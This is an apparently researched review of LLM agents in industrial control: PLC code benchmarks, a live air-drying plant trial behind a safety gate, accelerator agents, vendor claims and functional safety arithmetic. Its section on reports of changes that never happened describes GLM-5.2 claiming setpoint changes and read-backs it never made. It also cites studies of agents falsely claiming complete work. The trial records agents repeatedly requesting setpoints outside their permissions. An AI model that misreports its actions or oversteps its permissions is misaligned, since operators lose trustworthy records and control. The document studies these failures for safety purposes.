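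These figures measure how well the diagrams match expert-reviewed ones. Koziolek and colleagues did not run the diagrams for the evaluation. They also left out the logic between the main blocks, such as Boolean expressions and timers, because engineers can write it correctly in many ways. The motor's mistake is in this kind of logic. The 65 project tasks in the SemaPLC study are based on the same narratives, and the programs were run in that study. Even with GPT-5.5, no system scored above 65.4 out of 100. The score requires exact agreement with one reference, so it may also penalise some valid alternatives.

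The reported labour saving of 94–96% excludes the time needed to check that a diagram does what the narrative requires. Koziolek and colleagues estimate that this check takes a median of 43 minutes per section, with or without the system. They assume that drawing a diagram by hand takes two to three times as long (86 to 128 minutes), compared with 5 minutes to correct a generated one. Including the check, the total falls from 129–171 minutes to 48, a saving of 63–72%. All of these times are estimates, and an engineer may need longer to check a diagram that someone else, or a model, has drawn.

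### When the test repeats the program's mistake

If a language model misunderstands a requirement when it writes a program, it may repeat the mistake when it writes the properties used to check that program. Kim and colleagues found such a case in Agents4PLC. A gripper had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor confirmed when the receiver had it. The language model took the signal to mean that the receiver was ready, so the program waited for it before opening the gripper, and the workpiece never moved. The generated properties contained the same misreading, and the model checker proved them. This one program caused all three failures among the 40 cases with verified properties.

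People make such mistakes too. PLC engineers audited the 117 small tasks that Tu and colleagues took from the Agents4PLC benchmark and found that 43 had defects in their properties or reference answers. Some properties contradicted each other, and others were true of any program.

One response is to have the model write the tests before the code, in a separate conversation. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* evaluates this method. The model writes five programs, repairs those that do not compile and selects the one that does best on its tests. Success rose from 74.6% to 83.3%, but most of the gain came from generating several programs and repairing them, and selection by the tests added 1.6 percentage points. Of 138 usable test sets in a smaller study, only 75 agreed completely with the reference program. The others would have failed a correct program on at least one test. Such tests can help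 to rank programs, but they are a poor basis for approving one.

Simulation offers a more independent check. The gripper error became obvious once the sensor signal depended on the workpiece actually arriving. But a simulator also reflects its developers' assumptions about the plant, and Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulator with measurements from real equipment.

Engineers can also look for parts of the program that the tests never reached. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) measured the effect of such gaps by giving Claude recordings of a controller's inputs and outputs and asking it to reconstruct the program. For 43 of 47 programs, the reconstruction matched the recording exactly. On inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, such as a counter reaching its maximum, average agreement with the original fell to 83% of scans. For one pulse generator, agreement fell from 100%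 to 13%.

For 31 programs with errors on these inputs, Chang and Khan gave the model one more recording that exercised the rare behaviour. Agreement on further inputs of this kind rose from 80% to 98%. Most of the errors had therefore come from missing evidence. Engineers can supply this evidence before start-up by forcing resets, faults and limits that seldom occur in normal operation, but they still have to know what the controller should do in each case. Chang and Khan could check against the original programs, whereas engineers at a new plant have only the written requirements.

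## Live setpoint changes on an industrial air-drying plant

An agent that adjusts setpoints keeps making decisions while the plant runs, whereas a generated program stays fixed once engineers have loaded it. Evidence of such agents working on real equipment is rare. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning and found only four with pilot-level evidence. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, October 2026) reports one of the most detailed live tests, with 14 runs in which LLM agents could change setpoints on an industrial air-drying plant.

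### The plant and its description

The plant belongs to the Korea Institute of Energy Research and supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Battery factories need similar equipment for the rooms where they make cells. This kind of air conditioning takes about 43% of the energy used in making battery cells, according to *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins* (Joo, Han and colleagues, 2026), which models the same plant.

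Engineers measure the dryness of air by its dew point, the temperature at which its moisture starts to condense; drier air has a lower dew point. This plant can dry air to a dew point of about −40 °C with a rotating wheel of moisture-absorbing material. Air on its way to the chamber passes through two thirds of the wheel and leaves its moisture there. Air at about 130 °C passes through the other third and removes the absorbed moisture. A PLC controls the wheel, the air handler and the chamber, which are all commercial products, and research groups use the plant every day.

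The agents had limited supervisory authority. They could request a new setpoint, while the PLC and local controllers still ran the fast loops.

Joo and Kim built the agents a knowledge base covering the plant's equipment, its measurements and the lessons of past incidents. An agent received it either as about 45,000 characters of text in its prompt or through query tools that returned one entry at a time.

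### One path for every command

Every setpoint change had to go through a single safety gate:

1. The gate checks that the command names the allowed setpoint. Each run allowed only one.
2. It checks that the new value is within the permitted range, such as 3% to 7% for the humidity setpoint.
3. It looks for recent human activity, so that the agent does not interfere with someone using the plant.
4. It compares the change with two limits, one for a single step and one for the accumulated change.
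5. It enforces a waiting time between changes.
6. If the command passes, the software writes the value to the PLC, reads it back to confirm it, and records it in a log.

The gate also logs refused commands and returns the reason to the agent. These checks are simple comparisons, so unlike the forecasts in the two simulated plants, they don't need an accurate plant simulation. But the gate would accept a humidity setpoint of 6% even if the air were already too humid.

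### Fourteen runs on two tasks

The main model was GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and was the leading open-weight model in June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). OpenAI's closed model gpt-5.6-sol also carried out some of the dew-point runs. The software gave the agent its task and then prompted it every ten minutes to continue. A run ended when the agent declared the task complete, its time ran out, the gate rejected five commands in a row, or one of the plant's own safety rules stopped it. The software then restored the original setpoint.

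| | Dew-point task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C | Raise the chamber temperature by 0.3 to 0.9 °C |
| Allowed setpoint | Humidity, 3–7% | Supply-air temperature, 15–21 °C |
| Runs that reached the band | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Time from first command to band | 15–21 minutes | 57–65 minutes |

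A run counted as successful when the 30-minute average of the measurement entered the band. In the dew-point task, the average also stayed there until the run ended.

The dew-point task needed very few decisions. In one run, GLM-5.2 raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, then cut it to 5.5% as the dew point neared the top of the band. In another run on the same night, the agent chose 6% and left it there. A short script might have done as well, since it would only have to move one number in a known direction, but the live runs did not test one.

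The sample is also small. Even if the eight runs had been independent, eight successes would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. Joo, Han and colleagues give the dew-point sensors' accuracy as ±2 °C, but the target band is only 3 °C wide, so a reading inside the band does not prove that the true dew point was there. The readings are better evidence that the dew point moved in the right direction.

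The temperature task was harder because the chamber responds slowly and weakly. Each degree added to the supply-air setpoint eventually warms the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, with a time constant of about three hours. The software prompted the agent about 18 times within one time constant, so each time the agent could see only part of the effect of its earlier changes.

In the successful temperature runs, the chamber responded faster than these figures suggest. After one hour, a process with a three-hour time constant has completed 1 − e^(−1/3), or 28%, of its response. A change of 3 °C, the gate's cumulative limit, would warm the chamber by 0.13 to 0.17 °C in that time, and a change across the full 6 °C range by 0.26 to 0.34 °C. But in four runs the average rose by at least 0.3 °C in about an hour. Other sources of heat may have contributed, or the chamber may respond faster at first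 than a single time constant implies. Runs from the same starting conditions without a setpoint change would help distinguish these explanations.

The two unsuccessful runs started on weekdays, after other users' experiments had left the chamber warmer than its equilibrium, so it would tend to cool while the agent was supposed to warm it. One run ended after 41 minutes, less time than any successful run took to reach the band. In the other, the agent issued no command for three hours. Joo and Kim conclude that neither run shows whether the band was reachable. The second is still a failure of the agent, because it made no attempt to warm the chamber.

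Neither task involved an equipment fault, a product that could spoil, or goals that conflicted. The runs show that the agents could make small, reversible adjustments to one setpoint on this plant. They provide no evidence about how the agents would handle an emergency, or how often they would make a serious mistake over months of operation.

### Twenty-five refused commands

The gate received 61 commands and refused 25 of them, or 41%.

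| Result | Commands |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 36 |
| Refused: setpoint not allowed in this run | 15 |
| Refused: over the cumulative limit | 9 |
| Refused: step too large | 1 |

Of the 15 commands for setpoints that were not allowed, 11 were for the chilled water, three for the wheel and one for a fan. The software rejected two other commands before they reached the gate because they named setpoints that are not writable on the plant.

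The refusals are a poor measure of unsafe behaviour because the agents were given the goal but not the permitted setpoint or its limits, which they had to learn from the refusals. The requests to adjust the chilled water were also reasonable on engineering grounds, and an engineer with the same instructions might have made them, since the guidance in the plant's own knowledge base is to adjust it together with the supply-air temperature.

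Some of the refused changes might have had little effect. In the dew-point run that settled on 6% humidity, the agent first tried to change the wheel's setpoint. Joo, Han and colleagues had earlier slowed the wheel's drive from 60 to 50 Hz, and the chamber's dew point moved by no more than 0.1 °C.

Repeated requests are harder to excuse. In one temperature run, the agent kept requesting changes after it had reached the cumulative limit, even though the gate had already reported that limit to it, and the run ended after five refusals in a row. The task was partly to blame, because the agent's goal was a rise of 0.6 °C and the limit allowed only about 0.5 °C, though 0.3 °C would have been enough to enter the band.

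A better test of obedience would state the permissions in the prompt and count the remaining violations. The existing count still shows what would have reached the PLC without the gate. An agent that knows how a plant's parts are connected may try any setpoint relevant to its goal, including ones that other people depend on. During the 14 runs, all setpoint changes went through the gate, and every run ended with the original value restored.

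### Reports of changes that never happened

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes it had not made. The clearest case was the temperature run without commands, in which GLM-5.2 reported five changes over 3 hours and 10 minutes. For four of them, it gave values it had supposedly read back from the plant. It twice detected that the real setpoint had not changed and attributed the difference to the plant.

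An operator who relied on these reports would have concluded that the plant was not responding to commands, and might have looked for a fault in working equipment. Checking the gate's log would have immediately corrected this mistake, because the log contained no commands for that period.

Joo and Kim also had two judges compare each factual claim with the evidence the agent had in that turn (the software's prompt and any tool call results).

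| Runs | Claims without support, range across runs |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, all runs | 24–68% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 4–19% |
| GLM-5.2, dew-point task with query tools | 47–59% |
| Same, with readings supplied and a reminder to use tools | 31–38% |

An unsupported claim can be true. If the agent correctly remembered a reading from ten minutes earlier, its claim could count as unsupported because the evidence came from another turn. Joo and Kim defined the scoring rule while the runs were under way, and the main judge, gpt-5.6-sol, scored its own reports. The two judges agreed closely on which runs had the most unsupported claims, but less closely on individual turns.

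The difference between the models probably has much to do with how often they took plant readings. The gpt-5.6-sol agent took readings in every turn, while many of GLM-5.2's unsupported claims came from turns in which it had called no tool. In two runs, Joo and Kim therefore set the software to include current readings in every prompt and to ask again for a tool call if the agent answered without one. The share of unsupported claims fell but remained above 30%. These runs were also shorter and made both changes at once, so the added readings alone may not explain the improvement.

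Agents make false reports in other settings too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files. GPT-5.6-sol left at least one file unopened in 59 of its 100 runs, and in 56 of those it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the omission. Its better record on the drying plant therefore does not show that it reports accurately in general. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, gave a misleading account in 39 of 60 incomplete reviews.

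The software around a model can make such reports more or less likely. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found that 13 older models reported tool results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of cases, depending on the model. The main reason was that the test software accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same response, then ended the task before the tool could run. Checks help only partly. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately caused tool faults and added a monitor that compared the agent's work with the actual tool outputs. The share of runs that ended in a wrong answer stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

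Joo and Kim conclude that the safety gate's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what happened. The log is reliable because the gate writes it as part of carrying out each command. But it covers only commands, so if an agent misreports a temperature or the cause of an alarm, someone has to check its claim against the sensor data.

### Testing what the agents knew about the plant

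Joo and Kim separately tested whether agents understand the plant, using nine tasks based on its records and hypotheses registered in advance. They tested four open-weight models, ranging in size from Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, to GLM-5.2. For each task, they identified the most plausible error and measured how often the models avoided it.

In one task, the agent had to check whether a planned series of starts and stops of the wheel was running on schedule. The unit's automatic control had stopped the wheel twice outside the schedule, which could easily be mistaken for a fault. Given only the names and units of the measurements, GLM-5.2 invented a meaning for a status code in one trial, but it still didn't blame a fault because it checked the record of control actions. When its prompt described the plant, it recognised the automatic stops after three tool calls.

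Names and units alone made the largest difference, raising the rate at which the models avoided the error from about 6% to 60.5%. Adding the plant description raised it to 80.2%, a gain of about 20 percentage points with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3 to 38 points. This second gain also depends on a revision of the scoring rules. Under the rules as registered, the description raised the rate by 14 points, from 69.8% to 84.2%.

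Individual tasks differed widely from the average. In four of the nine, the models already avoided the error in every completed trial, so the description could not improve the result. In the three tasks whose answers the description stated, the rate of avoiding the error rose by 45 to 70 points. In the two whose lessons it did not contain, the rate rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other. The agents evidently used the information they received, but the test is weak evidence that the description helps with problems its writers had not foreseen.

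Joo and Kim had expected larger models to benefit more, but found no such pattern. A second score, which gives points for each element of a good answer, rose by about 0.2 for the smallest model and the largest alike. With the description, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.737, more than GLM-5.2 without it (0.672). This matters to a plant that has to run a small model on its own network. The form of the information mattered too:

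| Form of the knowledge | Average of four models | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | 0.777 | 0.737 | 0.891 |
| Same text with its sentences shuffled | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.848 |
| Query tools | 0.638 | 0.407 | 0.911 |
| Plant documents behind a search tool | 0.597 | 0.538 | 0.771 |

The query tools worked well for GLM-5.2, which used them in every trial. Qwen3.5-9B also used them in most trials but returned no answer in 13 of 27. EXAONE-4.5-33B used them only twice in 27 trials.

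The models rarely consulted the plant's operating journal. In the diagnosis tasks, they called its search tool in 4 of 80 trials, and two of the four models never called it. Removing the records of the relevant incidents from the journal changed the average score by less than 0.01.

Another experiment, with 144 trials, tested whether the lessons themselves were useful. The descriptions of two incidents already contained the lesson, and when Joo and Kim removed it so that it appeared only in the journal, the score fell by about 0.20. In one case, the lesson was to stop an oscillation by switching the drying unit from automatic to manual. The models earned all the points for this step when the lesson was in the prompt, but only 41% of the points when it was only in the journal. Putting the original journal entry into the prompt restored the score, so the models could use the entry once it was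 there.

In that experiment, the researchers had already chosen the right entry. During a new incident, nobody knows which entry will help, and the plant's journal and documents total about 1.5 million characters. Joo and Kim therefore recommend adding each lesson to the knowledge base soon after the incident, which requires someone to recognise the lesson.

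## How far industrial use has gone

Fourteen short runs on one air-drying plant are a small sample, but few published tests have let an LLM agent change anything on working equipment. In May 2026, Henkel and colleagues published a broader review of industrial agents built on foundation models. They searched the literature on 8 September 2025, so their review omits later work, including most of what accelerator laboratories have published about their agents.

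### Mostly prototypes

The review rates the systems in its 88 papers on the technology readiness scale, which NASA developed for space hardware.

| Readiness levels | What they cover | Papers | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic principles to proof of concept | 14 | 15.9% |
| 4–6 | Laboratory validation to demonstration | 66 | 75.0% |
| 7–9 | System prototype to operational use | 8 | 9.1% |

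Even the eight papers in the top group do not necessarily describe agents in daily use, because level 7 means a prototype working in its intended surroundings. Henkel and colleagues often had to infer the level from how a paper described its tests. They also used "industrial" broadly. Only 19 of the 88 papers are about production and manufacturing control. The largest group, with 34 papers, covers operations and networks, from power grids to cloud computing.

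Most of the agents help people do their work:

| Purpose | Papers | Share of all 230 purposes recorded | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User assistance | 71 | 30.9% | 81% |
| Process optimisation | 37 | 16.1% | 42% |
| Monitoring | 36 | 15.7% | 41% |
| Diagnosis and fault management | 24 | 10.4% | 27% |
| Control | 23 | 10.0% | 26% |
| Planning | 15 | 6.5% | 17% |

The two percentages differ because one paper can have several purposes. In an earlier review of conventional software agents and digital twins, which used the same categories, planning made up 35.6% of the purposes and user assistance did not appear. Henkel and colleagues suggest that hallucination and instability may have kept language models out of planning, where conventional optimisation methods already work well.

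The limitations that the papers report need the same care. Limited generalisation, such as testing only in simulation or at one site, accounts for 44 of 308 mentions (14.3%). Hallucination and instability account for 33 (10.7%), problems with data for another 33, and computing cost and latency for 29 (9.4%). These percentages are shares of mentions, although the review's chart captions call them shares of papers. If each mention came from a different paper, 38% of the papers would have reported hallucination or instability, and 33% computing cost or latency. A paper that mentions neither may not have tested for them.

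The review credits real-time capability to 27 papers (30.7%). It uses the term for systems that can react under tight time limits, even if they aren't guaranteed to do so every time. Several papers called their systems "real-time" without giving a response time, and the reviewers accepted this. In some cases the fast part was a conventional component, such as a sensor monitor, and the language model may have been much slower. The figure therefore doesn't show that 30.7% of the agents could meet a PLC's deadlines.

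The 9.1% share of deployed systems may be too low, since companies often keep working systems secret and their engineers have little reason to write papers once a product is past the prototype stage. Companies probably have even less reason to publish failed trials. The figure describes the research literature and can't be used to estimate how many plants run such agents.

### An experiment at the Advanced Light Source

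Some of the most detailed public accounts come from particle accelerator laboratories, which usually publish their methods. Accelerators resemble large plants, with operators running many magnets, pumps and power supplies from a central control room. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM agent at the Advanced Light Source in California, an electron ring that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. The ring's control system has over 230,000 channels (values that software can read or set). Losing the beam typically wastes at least half an hour.

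The published test concerned magnets with an adjustable gap. The physicists wanted to know whether the beam size at a given gap depended on the direction in which the gap had been moving, an effect called hysteresis. One typed request led to these steps:

1. The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The operator can inspect it and change it.
2. A small language model turns "the last three days" into dates, and an agent finds the right channels in a database of about 10,000.
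3. A first script finds the largest and smallest gap of each magnet in the archived data.
4. The model writes a second script to move each gap from largest to smallest and back. An operator has to approve it because it writes to the machine.
5. The script runs. At each of 30 gap settings in each direction, it waits five seconds and then measures the beam size five times in about a second.
6. A third script plots the results, which showed no significant hysteresis.

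An ordinary script does the timing, so the model's response time does not affect the measurement. This is similar to having a model write PLC code before operation, except that the script may run only minutes after the model writes it. The control system applies the same safety limits to the script as to an operator. The operator has to notice any mistake in the code that stays within those limits, and the PLC benchmarks showed that a faulty program can easily look correct.

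Hellert and colleagues report that preparation time fell by two orders of magnitude, from several hours to a few minutes. The measurement still took about an hour, so if manual preparation would have taken four hours, the whole job shrank from five hours to a little over one. The manual preparation time is an estimate of what such tasks typically take. The paper demonstrates only one task and gives no failure rate or record of use over months.

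The agent runs on Osprey, a framework also from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. At the Advanced Light Source, every write needs an operator's approval. But users can change the approval settings while the system is running by typing a short command (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, *Osprey*, 2025). Another laboratory could therefore use the same software with much less supervision.

### Mostly reading at the Advanced Photon Source

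The Advanced Photon Source near Chicago gives Osprey narrower tasks. According to *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the large majority of the deployment is read-only. In one case, the agent went through two years of archived data on the beam position monitors, separated brief glitches from real faults, and identified the worst units for repair.

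In another case, the agent looked for the source of a 60-hertz motion in the beam. The data it needed did not exist, so the agent triggered a fast recording of the magnets' power supplies. One supply had a far stronger 60-hertz signal than its neighbours, and engineers have scheduled it for inspection. If the agent was wrong, the result will be an unnecessary inspection.

Where the agent is allowed to send commands, software checks each one against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each channel. So far the agent acts only within set measurement procedures. One of these measures emittance, the spread of the beam's particles in position and direction, in the injector that feeds the ring. The agent selects the configuration and starts an existing routine that scans the magnets. Du and colleagues consider this more robust than having the agent write the scan itself, wherever a validated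 routine is available. It also means the operator doesn't have to review new code.

The protection does not prevent conflicts between agents. The accelerator has a single control system with a few million channels, and Osprey does not yet arbitrate when agents try to use the same subsystem. One agent could change a magnet while another was measuring the beam's response to a different magnet, even if every command was within its limits. Du and colleagues have not found this to be a practical problem while so few procedures are allowed to write, but they expect to need arbitration as agents gain autonomy. Their account of Osprey gives examples of what the agent found, but no error rates or operating hours.

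### Other accelerators

*Agentic AI as a Middle Layer for Accelerator Control* (Hellert, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Osprey was in use at six US accelerator facilities by May 2026. *Status of Osprey* (Hellert, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the ITER fusion experiment and the Extremely Large Telescope, both still under construction, are applying the same architecture. Neither conference abstract specifies what the agents may write to the control system. A deployment can consist mainly of searches and analysis, as the Chicago example shows, so the number of sites reveals little about how much control the agents have.

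Hellert (2026), Osprey's lead developer, says in the July talk *Osprey* that deployment at operating facilities is challenging because production machines offer little time for development and the operational risk is high. Hellert argues for dedicated test facilities where a failure would not interrupt anyone's research.

*ILLUMINE, Agents, and the Path to Closed-Loop Control at LCLS* (Lamouchi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of agent tools during real operator shifts at an X-ray laser at the SLAC laboratory in California. The tools helped with device access, shift logs and setting up data analysis. Closed-loop control between the accelerator and the experiment is still only planned. The agents would start in shadow operation, where their output changes nothing, and later act within fixed limits.

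German laboratories report being at a similarly early stage. *Early experiences with agentic generative AI for EuXFEL operations support* (Sohn and Hauf, November 2025) describes prototype agents that take over operational tasks. *An LLM based AI assistant to support the operation of GSI/FAIR accelerators* (Niedermayer, 2026) presents an assistant that runs on the laboratory's own computers and guides shift operators.

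Agents can have more freedom at a single beamline, where a mistake is less likely to affect every other experiment. *Lightfall* (2026) describes a beamline control platform whose agent has the same permissions as the logged-in user, so it can set devices in a staff member's session. The systems that protect people and equipment are separate from the agent, and unsafe commands fail whether they come from a person or a model.

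### CERN's industrial control systems

More than 200 systems at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, use an industrial control framework called UNICOS, including technical infrastructure for the accelerators. Tam (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Operator Assistance for UNICOS Applications*, built an assistant that reads a device's status, alarms and links to other devices, and searches the operators' documentation. It has no tool for changing anything in the plant.

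In the published diagnosis, the assistant read status code 10 from a device, looked up its meaning and suggested a communication fault. It can also explain the symbols on the control screens. The model misread these symbols at first because the images were too small, so Tam used software to enlarge the images fourfold.

A third function traces which signals control which parts of a symbol, a job that takes maintainers more than 30 minutes on average. Tam shows one example of each function and doesn't time the assistant on any of them. The project shows that a model can use live plant data, but it doesn't establish how often the model's advice is right or how much time it saves.

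CERN's work with Siemens concentrates on engineering. CERN openlab's *Industrial Edge-Cloud and AI-based Agents* describes agents that write PLC code. It also describes tests of virtual PLCs, which run a controller's program on standard computers. By the end of 2025, the project had only analysed possible uses in control rooms. *An overview on Virtualized PLCs and Agentic AI for Industrial Control Systems* (Berto, March 2026) presents custom tools for the code-writing agents.

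### What automation suppliers sell

Siemens sells the Eigen Engineering Agent, launched in April 2026, for PLC coding, screen design and device configuration (Siemens, 2026). The agent works in the engineering software before the plant runs, although Siemens's slogan is that it "brings AI to the physical world". More than 100 companies in 19 countries tried it in pilots.

Siemens claims that the agent works two to five times faster than manual methods and raises engineering efficiency by up to 50%. If efficiency means work done per hour, a 50% gain cuts total time by a third. Both claims can be true if the agent speeds up roughly 40% to 70% of the work. Siemens also claims up to 80% higher solution quality, but doesn't explain how it measured quality or which tasks it compared. Engineers would still have to test the programs, as with any generated PLC code.

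Honeywell (2025) announced a pilot of its Experion Operations Assistant, which advises operators, on a delayed coking unit at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The unit heats heavy oil residue to make lighter products and solid coke. According to the company, the assistant forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm, giving operators a chance to take corrective action. The announcement does not mention a language model, so the pilot may be evidence only about other kinds of AI.

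Twelve minutes would usually be enough for a person to read a warning and change a setpoint. But Honeywell does not report how many warnings were false or how many events the assistant missed. If the assistant also gave 50 false warnings, operators might soon ignore it.

*Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery*, a later Control Global article, reports a less favourable result. A model that predicted the level in the coke drums was 75% accurate, but the refinery did not keep it. The decision to switch drums also depended on conditions that the model did not cover. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* gives 15 to 25 minutes as a more useful warning time for predictions of steam loss.

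Honeywell now also advertises more autonomy. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, June 2026) announced a product for the chemical company Borouge International. "Autonomous" could mean anything from handling routine alarms automatically to changing setpoints in a closed loop. A product launch is also weak evidence of how a control room performs once operators use the product.

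### Buildings and power grids

The review by Neubauer and colleagues found that pilot-level evidence is rare for buildings. Henkel and colleagues cite two papers on building management and six on power grid operation and voltage control, but a study of grid control can be done entirely in simulation. The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB presents its GridCompanion agent as decision support for power-system control rooms, which suggests an advisory role.

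### Why the lack of reported accidents proves little

Neither the laboratories nor the suppliers report any physical damage or injury caused by an LLM agent in industrial operation. AI has been involved in deliberate attacks, which are a different problem from a plant's own agent making a mistake. Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs* describes a 2026 case in which people used AI-written code to break into controllers.

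The absence of reported accidents is weak evidence of safety, mainly because so few of these agents can change anything. An assistant that only reads data cannot open a valve, and at the Advanced Light Source an operator has to approve every write. Accident records from such systems are therefore a poor guide to the safety of an agent that acts alone.

The time in operation is also too short, or unknown. Suppose an agent causes a serious accident on average once in ten years of operation. The probability of no accident in T years is then

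e^(−T/10)

which is 61% after five years. An accident-free record of five years would therefore be likely even at this rate. To rule out such a rate with 95% confidence, operators would need about 30 accident-free years, for example ten similar plants for three years each. The laboratories and suppliers have not published the operating hours that this calculation requires.

The public might also never learn that an agent's mistake caused an accident. If an operator approves a bad setpoint that a model suggested, investigators may record an operator error. Companies have the same reasons to keep accidents confidential as they have for successful systems, and probably stronger ones.

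Near misses would provide evidence long before there were enough operating years to estimate an accident rate. Counts of rejected plans and blocked writes from the accelerators, like the log of refused commands at the air-drying plant, would show how often the agents' proposals need stopping.

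## What safety standards, law and official guidance require

Engineers were dealing with rare failures long before language models, in a field called functional safety. It covers systems such as emergency shutdowns, which may have to act only once in ten years but must work when needed. The field's main rules are voluntary standards, although a law, permit or contract can make them binding.

### Safety functions and integrity levels

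IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for safety systems that use electrical or programmable equipment. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Both start from a hazardous event, such as overheating in the heated tank. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when that event threatens. In the tank, the separate switch does this by cutting the heater's power at 85 °C.

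The company then works out how reliable the function has to be and gives it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, each level sets a range for the probability that it fails when needed. The last column shows how many independent tests without a failure it would take to show, with 95% confidence, that this probability is no higher than the upper end of the range.

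| Level | Permitted probability of failure on demand | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 |

For functions that act more often, the standards limit the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

These figures mean little if the same fault can both cause the overheating and disable the switch. IEC 61511 therefore requires the safety system to be independent enough of ordinary control that a failure there does not compromise protection. Unless a company builds its ordinary control system to the safety standard, it also may not assume a rate of dangerous failures below one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, for that system. An LLM agent that changes setpoints is part of ordinary control, so this limit applies however well the agent performs in tests.

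### How much evidence a low failure rate demands

Suppose the water in the tank would overheat about once in ten years, and the company accepts a dangerous overheating once in 5,000 years. The switch may then fail with a probability of

(1/5,000) / (1/10) = 0.002

which is in the range for SIL 2. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, the company would need 1,497 tests without a failure. If it waited for real overheating to provide the tests, it would need about 15,000 years.

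Engineers avoid the wait by using failure data for the parts. If the switch develops a hidden fault once in 250 years on average and a technician tests it every year, the average fault goes unnoticed for half a year. The probability that the switch is out of order at a given moment is therefore about 0.5/250, or 0.002.

This calculation works for parts that wear out, but software fails because of mistakes in its design, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return. The standards therefore prescribe how engineers must specify, write and test safety software, with stricter methods at higher levels. A language model lacks the kind of failure data that exists for switches, and its developers did not derive its behaviour from a specification of the tank.

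An LLM can affect safety without being part of the safety function. Suppose an LLM supervisor chooses the tank's setpoints and its mistakes cause one extra overheating every two years. The switch would then have to act 0.6 times a year instead of 0.1. With the same switch, a dangerous overheating would occur about once in 830 years. To restore the rate to once in 5,000 years, the company would need a switch with a failure probability of 0.00033, which is SIL 3.

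The company would also need evidence that the agent's mistakes are no more frequent than this. An agent that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so one dangerous decision every two years is one in 210,000. Showing a rate this low with 95% confidence would take about 630,000 representative decisions without a dangerous one, or six years of operation. Alhazmi's main model made 468 decisions in the simulated chemical plant. Even a benchmark success rate of 99.9% would allow about 105 wrong decisions a year, and the rate alone doesn't show how many would be dangerous.

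The same arithmetic applies to the checks around a model. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes a system in which the LLM only observes and fixed logic makes the safety-critical decisions. The LLM proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario. The fixed checks caught every invalid proposal of the kinds they covered, including all those in a separate test of 43 crafted proposals. Even if those 43 were a random sample, the result would be statistically compatible with checks that miss up to 6.7% of such proposals. It also provides no evidence about kinds of error the checks do not cover.

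### What the ISO and IEC documents on AI allow

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so a company cannot certify a product against it.

TR 5469 does not rule out AI in safety functions. The final draft, which ISO/IEC (2023) put to a vote that October, notes that established functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The draft sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety. The examples in the table apply this scheme to language models.

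| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions possible | A model decides when to cut the heater's power |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model looks for faults in the shutdown system |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A model writes the shutdown program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model changes setpoints |
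| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model plans maintenance from exported data |

The draft's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, which describes the LLM supervisor in the worked example. But according to a note, level C includes techniques whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. That is hard to reconcile with a supervisor whose mistakes raise the required safety integrity level from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

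The scheme also classifies AI by how well existing methods can assure its safety. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. A large language model is unlikely to qualify, because the draft describes machine learning as driven more by data than by a specification. The draft also warns that continued learning moves a system away from the behaviour engineers tested. A hosted model creates a similar problem when its provider changes it but keeps the same name.

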